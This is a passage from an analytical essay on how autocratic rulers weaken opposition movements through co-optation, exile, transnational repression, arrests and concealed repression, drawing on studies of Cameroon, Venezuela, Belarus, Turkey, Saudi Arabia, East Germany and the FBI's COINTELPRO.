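Causation may also run the other way, with a party being weak and centralized because its leader was open to being bought off. A leader who hopes to join the government has little reason to build branches that might rebel, and may prefer to keep decisions in their own hands. Accounting for past co-optation reduces this problem but cannot remove it, since a leader may plan a first deal years in advance.

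### Splitting the opposition

Some deals nearly end a party's opposition. In Cameroon, the second-largest opposition party repeatedly sat out presidential elections and supported President Paul Biya. In Gabon, the government controlled 29 of the 35 registered opposition parties in the mid-2000s, according to Buckles. A leading critic of the country's human rights record became deputy prime minister and endorsed the president for re-election.

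A ruler can benefit from co-optation even if the politicians he appoints keep running against him. Arriola and colleagues model two opposition politicians who can unite behind one candidate or run separately. If they unite and win, the one who stood aside gets a cabinet post. If the incumbent wins, he can give the post to someone in his own party or to an opponent. When the opposition has united, the only opponent he can appoint is its candidate, so the politician who stood aside gets nothing.

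Suppose the incumbent has a 0.6 chance of beating two opposition politicians if they unite and a 0.8 chance if they run separately. A cabinet post is worth 30 and the presidency is worth 100, counting any later terms. A politician who stands aside in return for a post can expect 0.4 × 30, or 12. Running separately would give that politician a 0.1 chance of becoming president, worth 10, so the two unite. But if the incumbent has a record of appointing opponents, each of the two has an even chance of getting a post whenever he wins. This adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 30, or 12, and brings the value of running separately to 22, so the opposition splits.

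The incumbent has to weigh this advantage against the anger of people in his own party who wanted the post. Suppose that each term in office is worth 40 to him, but only 30 if he gives the post to an opponent. The total he can expect from this term and any later ones is the value of a term divided by his chance of losing each election. That is 40/0.4, or 100, if he never appoints opponents, and 30/0.2, or 150, if he always does. A stronger incumbent, with a 0.9 chance of beating a united opposition and a 0.92 chance of beating a divided one, would do worse by appointing opponents, because his total would fall from 400 to 375.

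The model therefore implies that weaker incumbents should appoint more opponents, and that more candidates should run after such appointments. Arriola and colleagues tested both predictions on presidential elections in 35 African countries from 1990 to 2016. About 62 percent of incumbents had appointed at least one opposition politician to the cabinet. Elections that followed such appointments had nearly two more candidates, after accounting for the party system, the economy and other factors. The average across all elections was 8.6 candidates.

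Presidents who won smaller shares of the vote gave the opposition more cabinet seats. A president re-elected with 60 percent of the vote typically gave it about 25 percent of the seats, while one re-elected with 80 percent gave it about 15 percent. Among incumbents with below-average vote shares, those who appointed opponents were also more likely to win the next election.

Cameroon shows how this can develop over time. Biya won the 1992 election with only 40 percent of the vote and then appointed eight opposition members to his cabinet. He made more such appointments after later elections. The number of opposition candidates rose from five in 1992 to 22 in 2011, and the median candidate's vote share fell from 4 percent to less than 1 percent.

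A divided opposition might also make appointments easier, so the pattern across countries does not prove that appointments caused the divisions. Arriola and colleagues got similar results after accounting for the number of candidates in the previous election. They also calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 6.7 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the result. That makes a purely accidental link less likely, although the calculation depends on assumptions about how the two kinds of difference are related.

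A reputation for paying opponents helps the ruler in these elections because additional candidates divide the vote, but in the tenants' case it hurts whoever is paying, since each new organizer can start another campaign. We should therefore be cautious about applying evidence from cabinet appointments to strikes or street protests, where several organizers may bring out more people than one.

### Giving the organizer some of the reform

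A ruler can also offer policy concessions. Suppose the tenants' organizer wants no office but values the full reform at 60,000 for its own sake. If the ruler grants a sixth of it, winning the rest is worth 50,000 to the organizer, and the surplus from continuing falls to zero. If the ruler's cost is proportional to the share of the reform granted, the concession costs about 16,700, which is less than the 20,000 at stake but more than eight times the cash price.

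The concession may still be better than cash. It reduces what every later organizer with the same motive could win, whereas the ruler would have to bribe each of them separately. With nine or more organizers, the bribes would cost more than the concession. The activists also have less reason to desert, because the concession benefits them too.

But the concession could backfire if people take it as a sign of weakness. If the chance of winning the rest of the reform rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the organizer's surplus from continuing becomes (0.25 × 50,000) − 10,000, or 2,500. The ruler would have given up a sixth of the reform and made the campaign more attractive than before.

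The studies of cabinet appointments count posts, candidates and protests, so they don't show how often co-opted politicians win changes in policy. A minister who can give out jobs and contracts may help supporters without winning the reform they campaigned for.

Rulers sometimes make large concessions without being overthrown first. In another part of the thesis, Kavasoglu studied 161 ruling parties in autocracies between 1970 and 2015 and identified 96 changes of regime. In 25 of them, the incumbents carried out most of the reforms that led to democracy. When a regime changed, incumbents were more likely to have led the reforms if the ruling party was strong, with an extensive organization and members who stuck together. Leaders of such parties can expect to compete well in free elections, so they have less to lose from democracy. An opposition that wants reform may therefore get more from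 a confident ruler than from a frightened one, who has more reason to offer the opposition's leaders jobs.

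## Driving organizers into exile

An organizer who refuses every job and payment may still leave the country to avoid prison. In Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026), political scientists Isabelle DeSisto and Elizabeth Nugent define exile as emigration that a regime forces on someone to punish past or expected political activity. The force is often indirect. Jane Esberg and Alexandra Siegel studied 94 exiled Venezuelan opposition figures and found that at least 44 had left to escape detention, violence, threats or prosecution, while only three called their exile voluntary.

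A ruler can drive some opponents into exile while preventing others from leaving. Freedom House's *When Exile is Another Tool of Authoritarianism* (2024) notes that when the Venezuelan opposition leader Edmundo González fled to Madrid in September 2024, many other activists faced travel bans or had lost their passports.

### Why exile can be cheaper than prison

Exile separates an organizer from their followers without giving those followers a prisoner to free or a death to avenge. Suppose that arresting the tenants' organizer costs the ruler 3,000 and carries a 0.1 chance of a riot, while exile costs 1,000 and carries a 0.04 chance. Exile then lowers the total expected cost from 8,000 to 3,000. The lower chance of a riot is an assumption, but it seems reasonable, since people are less likely to see an organizer living safely abroad as a martyr.

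An exiled organizer can keep working against the ruler. If the campaign still has a 0.05 chance of winning with its organizer abroad, exile is worth 0.6 × 0.15 × 100,000, or 9,000, and the ruler gains 6,000 after costs, compared with 4,000 from arrest. But if the campaign keeps a 0.12 chance, the gain from exile is only 1,800. The ruler should prefer exile to arrest only if it cuts the campaign's chance to less than about 0.083.

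Foreign money can determine whether the campaign survives. With a 0.05 chance of winning, the organizer's surplus of 2,000 becomes an expected loss of 7,000, so an organizer with the old budget would give up. Another 10,000 from a foreign patron would make it worthwhile to continue.

An exile also loses things that money can't easily replace. The tenants' organizer can no longer check whether volunteers delivered their leaflets, or win people's trust by helping them in small disputes. People may also resent being asked to take risks by someone who is safe abroad. DeSisto and Nugent note that exile can damage an activist's legitimacy at home, and that Alexei Navalny strengthened his credibility by returning to Russia.

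In exchange, exiles gain safety, new allies and the freedom to speak. They can lobby foreign governments and send money home. Some use their skills in their new country, as the Forty-Eighters did in America, and that work doesn't threaten the ruler they left behind.

### How exile changed what Venezuelans said

Exile shifted the attention of Venezuelan opposition figures from problems at home to what foreign governments might do. Esberg and Siegel collected about 5.3 million tweets by 357 politicians, activists and journalists from January 2013 to May 2020. They compared what each exile wrote before and after leaving, and used the people who stayed as a comparison group to account for events that affected everyone.

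After people went into exile, the share of their posts about diplomacy, sanctions or military intervention more than doubled. The change appeared within two months and lasted for at least a year. Military intervention was still rarely discussed, at 0.12 percent of all posts in the study, but most of the relevant posts were favorable. Exiles also criticized the government more harshly, accusing it more often of drug trafficking, dictatorship and political killings.

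The exiles' complaints about blackouts, water shortages and other failing services fell by about half. The share of their posts about protests also fell, by around 0.75 percentage points from an average of 4.9 percent, although this estimate is less certain. They wrote more in English and had more exchanges with people outside Venezuela. One former politician told Esberg and Siegel that abroad "there's no political cost to doing or saying anything". But greater freedom would not explain why exiles wrote less about blackouts, so the researchers think the exiles' new contacts also mattered.

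Esberg and Siegel examined the six months before each departure because the government might have driven out people who were already becoming more radical. Their results held when they allowed each person's posts to follow a separate trend. The posts show what exiles said in public, which may differ from what they believed. The posts also don't show whether Venezuelans at home found the exiles less persuasive. Still, someone who writes mainly about sanctions is probably doing less to organize people at home.

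### Does exile weaken the opposition?

DeSisto and Nugent found that revolutions lasted longer and killed more people when exiles took part. They started with Mark Beissinger's data on revolutionary episodes from 1900 to 2014. For each one, they recorded whether any challengers had been based in exile during the year before it began, where those exiles lived and what they did there. About 31 percent of the episodes involved at least one exiled challenger.

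The difference remained after accounting for the revolution's aims, whether it was urban or rural, and other factors. It was larger when the exiles lived in a neighboring country or the same region. In 1978–79, for example, some of the Sandinistas who overthrew Nicaragua's ruler launched attacks from Costa Rica. Revolutions were also longer and bloodier when exiles led the movement directly or won support from foreign governments. Libya, for instance, gave Chadian rebels supplies and bases during the civil war that began in 1965.

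But revolutions with exiles were not necessarily more likely to succeed. The comparison also cannot show whether exiling someone is a good idea for a ruler, because the data cover only revolutions that broke out. They omit exiles who gave up or whose movements collapsed without them. Countries heading for a long and violent conflict may also drive out more people beforehand. The study is good evidence that exile does not reliably neutralize an opponent, but it doesn't measure how often exile works.

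*I'll Be Back?* argues that former rulers in exile can also destabilize the countries they left, citing data on civil conflicts, coups and protests. But a deposed president may have money and friends in the army that a union organizer lacks, so this result may not apply to organizers.

Other evidence suggests that exile works in the ruler's favor. Inclusive Peace's *Trajectories of Exile Movements* (2025) finds that most exile movements spend decades abroad. Those away for more than a few years generally return because politics at home has changed, which suggests that they benefit from a regime's fall more often than they cause it.

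A ruler may gain more if followers leave too. Nearly eight million people have left Venezuela, and *Forced Displacement, the Perpetuation of Autocratic Leadership, and Development in Origin Countries* (2025) argues that their departure weakened the opposition and helped autocratic rule continue. Most of those who left were not organizers, but a movement also needs people to vote and march.

### Removing one challenger after another in Belarus

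A ruler can keep an opposition divided by removing whoever comes to lead it. In 2014, the political scientist Konstantin Ash argued that this had happened repeatedly in Belarus under Alexander Lukashenko, who has been president since 1994. The cycle has four steps:

1. Opposition leaders compete for foreign aid, and campaign in elections to show donors that they can mobilize supporters.
2. The most successful campaigner becomes the main challenger to the regime.
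3. After the election, the government arrests that person or drives them into exile.
4. The opposition splits, and new parties and leaders start competing for the aid.

Ash used news reports to track protests and repression through nine national elections and referendums between 1994 and 2011. Repression was concentrated after elections. After the 2010 presidential election, for example, the authorities detained seven of the candidates.

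The African presidents in the previous section used co-optation, encouraging rivals to run separately by offering some of them cabinet posts. Lukashenko gave his opponents almost nothing, according to Ash. Foreign donors supplied the money, and the arrests created vacancies for ambitious politicians to fight over. Ash therefore suggests that aid intended to strengthen the opposition may have helped divide it.

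The statistical evidence is stronger for the timing of this cycle than for its effects. Elections often bring protests, and almost any autocrat would respond with arrests. The claim that the arrests caused the splits rests on Ash's reading of Belarusian history, but personal rivalries and repeated defeats could also have contributed.

#### The 2020 election and its aftermath

In Belarus in 2020, the arrest of an opposition organizer led to a stronger challenger. Meduza's *He sparked Belarus’ 2020 protests and brought his wife into politics* (2026) describes how the election commission refused to register the popular blogger Siarhei Tsikhanouski as a presidential candidate but accepted his wife, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, a homemaker who entered the race to support him. The police detained him soon afterward, and she took over the campaign. Officially, she received 10 percent of the vote, but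 there are grounds to believe that she won. The day after the election, the authorities forced her to leave for Lithuania.

She has continued to lead the opposition from exile, which Meduza attributes to her presumed victory and her contacts with Western leaders. But her organization has lost influence inside Belarus. nmn.media's *Democratic Forces* reports that the groups around her came to focus on sanctions, political prisoners and the legal status of Belarusians abroad. Esberg and Siegel found a similar change among Venezuelans.

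Belarus has since forced many of its political prisoners into exile. According to *Former political prisoners*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency, Belarus released 617 political prisoners between July 2024 and December 2025 through pardons and negotiations over American sanctions. Of the 123 it freed in December 2025, it sent 114 to Ukraine and nine to Lithuania. It freed another 250 in March 2026, though not all of them left the country. Before expelling prisoners, officers often confiscated or destroyed their passports.

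Those who stay in Belarus can face up to ten years of police supervision, with a curfew from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The authorities may also press employers not to hire them. Mikola Statkevich, one of the candidates detained in 2010, refused deportation in September 2025 and went back to prison. Arab News' *Belarus frees opposition politician after stroke in prison, exiled leader says* (2026) reports that he was released in February 2026 after a stroke.

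Foreign governments may make concessions in exchange for these releases, a benefit to the ruler that the tenants' example leaves out. In September 2026, Belarus sent 25 more prisoners to Lithuania. According to RFE/RL's *Belarus Frees 25 Political Prisoners As US Says It Will Ease Sanctions* (2026), the American envoy said the United States had agreed to lift sanctions on two companies in return.

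Freed leaders can also become rivals of the people who replaced them. When Tsikhanouski came out of prison in June 2025, he said the authorities hoped he would try to take control and break up the opposition, and he promised not to. By the autumn of 2026 he was attacking his wife's legitimacy as leader and calling for a new governing board. Pozirk's *Cichanoŭski’s push for opposition reform lacks credibility and support* (2026) finds that only one couple among prominent opposition figures appears to back him. Maria Kalesnikava, another freed leader, has called for negotiations with Lukashenko, contrary to the exiled opposition's usual policy, according to Global Voices' *Is it useful to talk to a dictator?* (2026).

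Some of this fits Ash's account. Tsikhanouski has accused his wife of using photographs of prisoners to obtain Western grants, and has promoted a board to decide which media should get donors' money. But she has led the opposition from exile for six years, and no new challenger has appeared at home to restart the cycle. Harsher repression may have prevented one from emerging.

We also can't tell how much the releases contributed to the quarrels. Tsikhanouski's remark is weak evidence of the government's intentions, and sanctions relief would be reason enough to free prisoners. A commentator in the Kyiv Post offers the simpler explanation that the opposition becomes more divided as victory seems less realistic.

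### Why rulers pursue exiles

If an organizer can still do damage from exile, the ruler may try to reach them abroad, which researchers call transnational repression. An early report on the subject by Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, used three factors from the political scientist Yossi Shain to explain when rulers do this. Rulers consider how threatening the exiles seem, whether they have the means to reach the exiles, and what they could lose by trying.

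Digital communication has made exiled organizers more threatening to rulers, because exiles can now take part in politics at home every day. Rulers' methods of pursuing them abroad range from sending assassins, such as the Soviet agent who killed Leon Trotsky in Mexico in 1940, to asking another government to deport them. The risk to the ruler depends largely on how the host country reacts. If its government cooperates, the ruler has much less to fear from a diplomatic dispute and may not need to send anyone.

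Such cooperation was common in 2025. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, counted 126 physical incidents that year (acts such as killings, assaults, kidnappings, detentions and deportations). Of these, 69 took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where authoritarian governments helped one another. Freedom House attributes the year's incidents to 30 governments, most often China, Vietnam and Russia. It has recorded 1,375 incidents since 2014. According to The Jakarta Post's *Transnational repression worsened last year* (2026), at least 54 governments were involved over that period, more than a quarter of the world's total.

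These figures are probably too low, because victims may stay silent and some disappearances leave no evidence. They also exclude online harassment and pressure on relatives at home. Responsibility can be hard to establish even for a public attack. In July 2025 someone attacked the Belarusian opposition politician Pavel Latushka at a ceremony in Warsaw. The Kyiv Post reports that the attacker was probably a Belarusian whom the security services had blackmailed.

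A few attacks can frighten many exiles, so a ruler does not have to reach most of them. Nugumanova, Kamalov and Sergeeva note in *Exposure to Transnational Repression and Political Engagement* that earlier researchers consider transnational repression highly effective at silencing and isolating people abroad. In the tenants' example, a credible threat would make organizing from exile personally risky, just as the threat of prison did at home. But an attack could backfire if it persuaded the host government to protect the exiles or give them more support.

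## Arresting the leaders of unarmed movements

Arresting a leader can both weaken a campaign and anger its supporters. The campaign loses someone who raised money, checked volunteers' work and persuaded people that others would come. Everyone else sees the risk of taking part. But the arrest also gives people a shared grievance, and often a time and place to protest, such as the courthouse on the first day of the trial.

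Suppose the police arrest the tenants' organizer. Nobody provides the reward of 25 anymore, and fear of arrest raises the cost of joining from 20 to 30. A tenant who is angry enough to value protesting at 35 will march anyway. If 2,000 tenants feel that way, the protest will be four times as large as the group the organizer had recruited. But their anger may fade, and with nobody left to bring them back next month, the campaign for the reform could collapse soon after the neighborhood's largest protest.

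In *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty*, LeBas and Young (2024) followed the same Zimbabweans through the months around the 2018 election. They found that repression mobilized opposition supporters and people without a party, even though both groups thought taking part had become riskier.

### When prison proves that a leader is sincere

People may hesitate to risk their safety for a leader who only wants the ruler's job. Sander (2024), in *Revolutionary leaders and the punishment of critics*, shows how a leader can use the ruler's own punishments to remove this doubt. The game has four steps:

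1. The ruler chooses how harshly to punish critics and rebels.
2. The leader, who is either sincere or an office seeker, decides whether to criticize the ruler openly and accept the punishment.
3. Citizens see how harsh the ruler is and what the leader does, but not the leader's motive. They decide whether to revolt.
4. If they revolt, the leader takes power. A sincere leader changes the political system, while an office seeker keeps it.

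A citizen revolts if:

chance that the leader is sincere × satisfaction of joining a movement for real change > cost of revolting

Accepting punishment proves a leader's sincerity only if someone who merely wanted office would not accept the same punishment to gain power. A sincere leader must still be willing to accept it, and citizens must be willing to follow a leader they trust.

Suppose power is worth 60 to an office seeker and 80 to a sincere leader, who also wants to change the system. One leader in five is sincere. Following a leader known to be sincere is worth 50 to a citizen, and following an office seeker is worth nothing, so following a leader whose motive is unknown is worth 10 on average.

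| Repression | Citizen's cost of revolting | Leader's cost of speaking out | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 | 20 | People revolt even though they doubt the leader |
| Moderate | 15 | 40 | An office seeker would pay 40 to gain 60, so speaking out proves nothing and people stay home |
| Harsh | 30 | 70 | Only a sincere leader would speak out, so people can trust and follow one who does |
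| Very harsh | 55 | 110 | No leader speaks out, and people would not follow one who did |

Moving from moderate to harsh repression can raise this ruler's chance of losing power from zero to as much as 0.2, the chance that the leader is sincere. It could also stay at zero, because if people don't take even harsh punishment as proof of sincerity, a sincere leader has no reason to accept it. A ruler who knew all these numbers would stop at moderate repression, which also takes fewer resources. But he can only guess what his opponents would sacrifice, and if he punishes more harshly to be safe, he may convince people to trust the leader.

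Very harsh repression would protect the ruler again, but Sander points out that it may be so burdensome that holding office is hardly worthwhile. In that case, the ruler may prefer a small risk of revolution.

#### Mandela and Navalny

Nelson Mandela spent 27 years in prison, became the symbol of resistance to apartheid and was later elected president of South Africa. Sander uses him as an example of a leader who gained support by suffering repression. Mandela is an imperfect example for unarmed movements because he had helped found the armed wing of the African National Congress. His case also shows that the benefit can take a long time to arrive, since the apartheid government stayed in power throughout his imprisonment.

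Alexei Navalny returned to Russia in January 2021 after treatment in Germany for poisoning, although he expected the authorities to arrest him. He had discussed the plan with advisers, so Sander thinks it reasonable to assume that Navalny hoped to gain supporters. The police detained him on arrival. Protests broke out across Russia, but the police detained thousands of people. Within months, a court banned his organization as extremist. Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024, and Vladimir Putin remained in power.

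Navalny's return may have convinced many Russians that he was sincere without making it any safer to follow him, as in the table's case of very harsh repression. The model assumes that the leader takes power whenever the citizens revolt, whatever the punishment. It leaves out the possibility that the ruler keeps him in prison until he dies, as happened to Navalny.

The model assumes that citizens face no free-riding or coordination problems, so it explains why people might trust a leader but not how they manage to act together. A sincere leader may also be dangerous. Sander cites research showing that ideologically motivated leaders who win power are more likely than others to commit mass killings of unarmed citizens.

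### Evidence of backlash

Schulte and Steinert (2023) report in *Repression and backlash protests* that people are more likely to protest after the arrest of a leader than after other arrests. They traced whether each arrest in a worldwide sample of arrests of people from cultural identity groups had set off a protest, and compared leader arrests with other arrests made in similar circumstances. They found no statistically significant link between mass arrests and protest.

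Further tests suggest that people were responding to what the leader stood for. The leader's symbolic value was linked to protest, but membership of an organization did not explain the result. This fits the idea that people rally around a well-known prisoner. But rulers choose whom to arrest, and may leave alone the leaders whose arrest would cause the most anger. If so, the sample understates how much backlash such arrests could produce. A protest over an arrest also counts as backlash even if the movement never recovers from losing its leader.

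#### Saudi critics and their followers

Prison silenced well-known Saudi critics but made their followers more outspoken. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, identified 49 prominent people whom the government had imprisoned between 2010 and early 2017 in connection with their online activity. They included clerics, women's rights activists and anti-corruption campaigners. Of these, 36 still had active Twitter accounts. The researchers could compare tweets from before and after prison for the 25 whom the government had released.

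Arabic speakers rated the tweets on a scale from −1, for criticism, to 1, for support. The critics' tweets about the regime averaged −0.7 in the month before arrest and 0.15 in the month after release. Over the following year the average became negative again, but less so than before arrest. The former prisoners also tweeted less and almost stopped calling for collective action, which had made up only about 1.5 percent of their tweets.

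To study followers, Pan and Siegel sampled about 30,000 people who had replied to, mentioned or retweeted one of the prisoners both before and after the arrest. These people became more critical of the royal family, the religious authorities and government policy, and called more often for political change, including a constitutional monarchy or democracy. Less than 2 percent of their tweets engaged directly with the prisoners, and those became milder, largely because they repeated the prisoners' milder words.

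The arrests did not deter other prominent critics either. Pan and Siegel found 14 critics the government had not imprisoned whose tweets resembled the prisoners', and these critics continued to call for reform. Saudis also searched for the prisoners' names more often after the arrests on Google, where they had less reason to hide their interest.

The sample of followers may exaggerate the backlash because it excludes anyone frightened enough to stop mentioning a prisoner. Tweeting is also less dangerous than marching, especially if people believe that the government punishes only famous critics. Pan and Siegel expect backlash to be most likely where an arrest does not change how much risk onlookers think they face.

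#### Political prisoners in East Germany

Resentment over arrests may last long enough to help start a revolution. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, compared East German counties in 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell. Protest began earlier in counties where the state had imprisoned more people for political reasons, and the link held even for imprisonment in the mid-1980s.

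Counties with more opposition would probably have had both more prisoners and earlier protests. The researchers therefore accounted for how many surveillance operations the Stasi, the secret police, had run against suspected dissidents in each county. This only partly solves the problem, because the Stasi cannot have known about everyone who disliked the government.

Prison can give a future leader contacts, skills and the kind of credibility that Sander describes, and some former prisoners did join the protests of 1989. But Steinert and Dworschak's interviews with former prisoners suggest that protest came early mainly because of anger among the friends and colleagues whom prisoners had left behind.

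### Evidence that arrests reduce protest

In Turkey in 2013, protest fell when the police began to arrest activists away from demonstrations. The Gezi Park campaign started as a protest against the destruction of a park in Istanbul and spread to more than 79 cities. Surveys suggest that about 12 percent of adults took part. *The Effects of Selective and Indiscriminate Repression on the 2013 Gezi Park Nonviolent Resistance Campaign* (Demirel-Pegg and Rasler 2020) coded 1,416 events reported in a national newspaper and analyzed them day by day.

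The study distinguishes between selective and indiscriminate repression. Selective repression means arresting activists when they are not demonstrating, for instance in a raid on their homes. Indiscriminate repression means using force against whole crowds, with tear gas, water cannons or rubber bullets. Selective repression was associated with fewer protests and indiscriminate repression with more, and both results were statistically significant.

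The order of events fits these results. On June 15 the police cleared the park by force. Over the next two days thousands of people returned to the streets and unions called a national strike. On June 18 the police began a wave of arrests away from the demonstrations. They detained organizers, but also lawyers who represented protesters and medical workers who had treated them. On July 8, before a planned protest in the park, they arrested 48 members of Taksim Solidarity, the group that had begun the campaign.

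Protest began to decline at about the same time as these arrests, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the arrests caused. People may have been exhausted after three weeks. The measure of selective repression, which is the share of all arrests made away from demonstrations, can also rise just because demonstrations shrink. Suppose the police arrest 20 people at home and 80 at demonstrations, which makes the share 20 percent. If demonstrations shrink and the police arrest only 20 people there, the share rises to 50 percent, even though they still arrest 20 at home. Demirel-Pegg and Rasler got similar results from other statistical models, but they don't claim that the arrests ended the campaign.

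The evidence on force against crowds is stronger because it also comes from the people involved. In surveys, at least half of the participants in Istanbul said that seeing police brutality moved them to join. In an experiment that Demirel-Pegg and Rasler describe, other researchers showed Istanbul residents photographs of police violence. Anger explained the residents' reactions better than changes in how strong they thought the government was. The public sees much less when police raid one activist's home at dawn.

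Demirel-Pegg and Rasler also review two earlier studies with similar findings. In an undergraduate thesis on 21 American movements between 1960 and 1995, Noah Simmons found 12 cases in which a movement lost a leader to assassination or jail. Large-scale collective action declined after such losses. Christopher Sullivan studied Guatemalan police records from 1975 to 1985 and found less open dissent after the state targeted secret meetings, training and recruitment.

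#### Protesters in 149 countries

The broadest study, Onursal and Hobbs's *Protest and handcuffs*, published in August 2026, covers protesters in general. It analyzed how long it took for another protest to occur in 149 countries between 1991 and 2020. Governments responded to protests with arrests about 14 percent of the time, and arrests delayed the next protest. The delay was greatest when protesters had directly challenged the government's hold on power.

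Arrests that delay a movement's next protest don't necessarily reduce the total number of protests. Suppose a movement protests once a week. After some arrests it stops for four weeks, then protests twice a week for the next eight. Over the 12 weeks it holds 16 protests instead of 12.

This distinction may explain why the same two researchers, Onursal and Hobbs, seem to reach the opposite conclusion in a conference paper, *Handcuffs and Backlash*. The paper examined how often people protested after arrests at peaceful demonstrations. Arrests typically increased protest, but reduced it where the authorities systematically tortured detainees. The increase was smaller when an election was near, perhaps because voters could soon punish the government at the polls instead. Similarly, Castro (2024), in *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion*, found that arrests and beatings were associated with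 more protest in Chile in 2019.

Governments do not choose their responses at random, which complicates all these comparisons. If the police tend to arrest people at protests that were unlikely to continue anyway, the arrests will seem more effective than they are. If they arrest people mainly when a movement is growing, the arrests may seem to cause protests that would have happened without them.

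### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whom the authorities arrested, what the researchers measured and how long they followed events.

| Study | People arrested | What the researchers measured | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte and Steinert | Leaders and other members of cultural groups | Whether an arrest set off a protest | Reaction to one arrest | More protest after leader arrests |
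| Pan and Siegel | Prominent Saudi critics | Tweets | Up to a year | Prisoners less critical, followers more critical |
| Steinert and Dworschak | East German political prisoners | How early protest began in 1989 | Several years | Earlier protest |
| Demirel-Pegg and Rasler | Turkish activists away from demonstrations | Number of protests each day | One summer | Fewer protests |
| Onursal and Hobbs | Protesters in many countries | Time until the next protest | Until the next protest | Longer wait |

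Arresting a little-known activist who books the buses may damage a movement more than arresting someone famous, who may have done little of the daily organizing. It also causes less anger, because few people outside the movement have heard of the activist. In Turkey the police also detained many activists at once, which left fewer people to organize a protest about the arrests. Movements that spread the daily organizing among many people may be harder to stop with arrests.

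The two effects also differ in timing. A movement loses an organizer's work on the day of the arrest. Anger can bring out a crowd within days, but in East Germany resentment seems to have mattered years later, once people had a chance to act on it. A ruler who needs to survive the next month may therefore gain from arrests that make a later uprising more likely.

These studies suggest that arresting one admired leader often provokes protests, while systematically arresting organizers can reduce protests for a time. The second finding is less certain because it relies heavily on the Turkish case. None of the studies measures whether arrests stopped a movement from getting what it wanted.

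### Arrests that nobody sees

People can't protest against an arrest they don't know about. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2026) models a ruler who can hide repression, though hiding it takes resources. Activists first decide whether to organize. If they do, the ruler can concede to them, repress them openly or repress them in secret. The public sees concessions and open repression, but if it sees neither, it can't tell whether the activists were silenced or never existed. The public then decides whether to protest. Protest works only if there are organized activists with unmet demands.

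The public learns from open repression that a movement exists, so the ruler has a reason to repress in secret. But secrecy takes resources, and open repression also lowers the public's opinion of the activists. In the model, the ruler finds it easier to concede to activists whose success would benefit the public than to those whose success would harm it, so when he represses activists openly, people infer that their success would more likely have done harm.

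When it becomes easier for a ruler to hide repression, visible repression can fall while total repression rises. Suppose 100 activists organize. At first the ruler represses 20 of them secretly and 40 openly, and concedes to the other 40. Once hiding repression is easier, he represses 60 secretly and 20 openly, and concedes to 20. An outside observer sees half as much repression as before, but the total has risen from 60 to 80.

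Brazil's military government may have made such a trade-off between 1964 and 1979. It killed opponents in secret but made little effort to hide its censorship of books. Titova and colleagues compared the killings that a truth commission later uncovered with the share of submitted books that the government banned. Censorship tended to be lighter in years with more killings, with a correlation of −0.45. The evidence is modest because there are few years to compare and banning a book is a poor substitute for killing an activist.

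Steinert found that East Germany imprisoned fewer people for political reasons where it had more spies per person it was watching, and that it moved toward quieter forms of repression as it recruited more spies.

Titova and colleagues also estimated total repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025 and found it close to the maximum throughout, even in the early years when less was visible. The estimate is weak evidence of how much repression Russia was hiding, because their formula makes a high result likely. For example, if approval of the opposition fell from 30 to 28 percent in a month with visible repression every day, their index, which runs from 0 to 1, would still be 0.97.

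#### How hidden repression biases the studies

Hidden repression can distort studies of arrests in at least three ways:

- **Missing arrests.** Pan and Siegel needed arrests that the press had reported, and Demirel-Pegg and Rasler relied on a newspaper. If rulers hide the arrests most likely to cause anger, the arrests that researchers can study will cause less backlash than the hidden ones would have caused in public.
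- **Misleading comparisons.** A town or month with no reported arrests may have had secret ones. Researchers who treat it as free of repression will misjudge what arrests do.
- **Missing organizers.** Some people never start a campaign because they expect to go to prison. The threat has worked, but there is no arrest or protest to count.

Rulers can also prevent protest without arresting anyone. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025) distinguish repression that follows a protest from measures that prevent one, such as blocking access to a public square. A government that relies on prevention may look tolerant in records of arrests and beatings.

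These biases work in different directions. Secret arrests that end a campaign would make leadership removal look less effective than it is, while missing evidence of public anger would make it look safer. We can't correct for them without knowing what the authorities hid, and we usually learn that only when someone opens or leaks their files.

### The FBI's search for a "messiah"

The files of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) show a democratic government secretly targeting political leaders. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a set of covert programs against domestic political groups. In August 1967 it told its field offices to disrupt and discredit what it called Black nationalist hate groups, along with their leaders and supporters.

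One of the program's goals, according to an FBI memo of March 4, 1968, was to "prevent the rise of a 'messiah'" who could unify and inspire the militant Black nationalist movement. The memo named Martin Luther King Jr., Stokely Carmichael and Elijah Muhammad as people who wanted that position. It described Muhammad as less of a threat because of his age, and King as a real contender if he abandoned nonviolence. FBI officials also understood that a dead leader could still be useful to a movement, writing that Malcolm X, whom gunmen had killed in 1965, was now its martyr.

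The FBI also tried to ruin leaders' reputations. In 1964 it mailed King recordings it had secretly made in his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. King had repeatedly gone to jail for the civil rights movement, which in Sander's model would be evidence of his sincerity. Exposing his private life could have damaged people's trust in him without giving them another arrest to protest.

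Arrests could serve the same purpose if they looked like ordinary police work. The 1968 memo cited Philadelphia as an example. The FBI had alerted the local police to the Revolutionary Action Movement, a small militant group. In the summer of 1967, the police arrested its leaders on every possible charge until they could no longer pay bail, and the leaders spent most of the summer in jail. A researcher working from newspapers could easily have recorded the arrests as unrelated criminal cases.

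The public learned about COINTELPRO only after burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent copies to newspapers. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church published a detailed account in 1976. The files are strong evidence of what the FBI wanted and did, but not of how much it weakened the movement. King's assassination a month after the memo, disputes among activists and changes in the law also affected Black politics in those years.

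## Capturing or killing the leaders of armed groups

Researchers have far more evidence about removing the leaders of armed groups than about removing those of unarmed movements, because governments have hunted the leaders of armed groups for decades. The political scientist Jenna Jordan examined 1,276 cases between 1970 and 2016 in which states targeted terrorist leaders for arrest or killing in *Leadership Decapitation* (2019). Scholars still disagree about whether removing leaders works.

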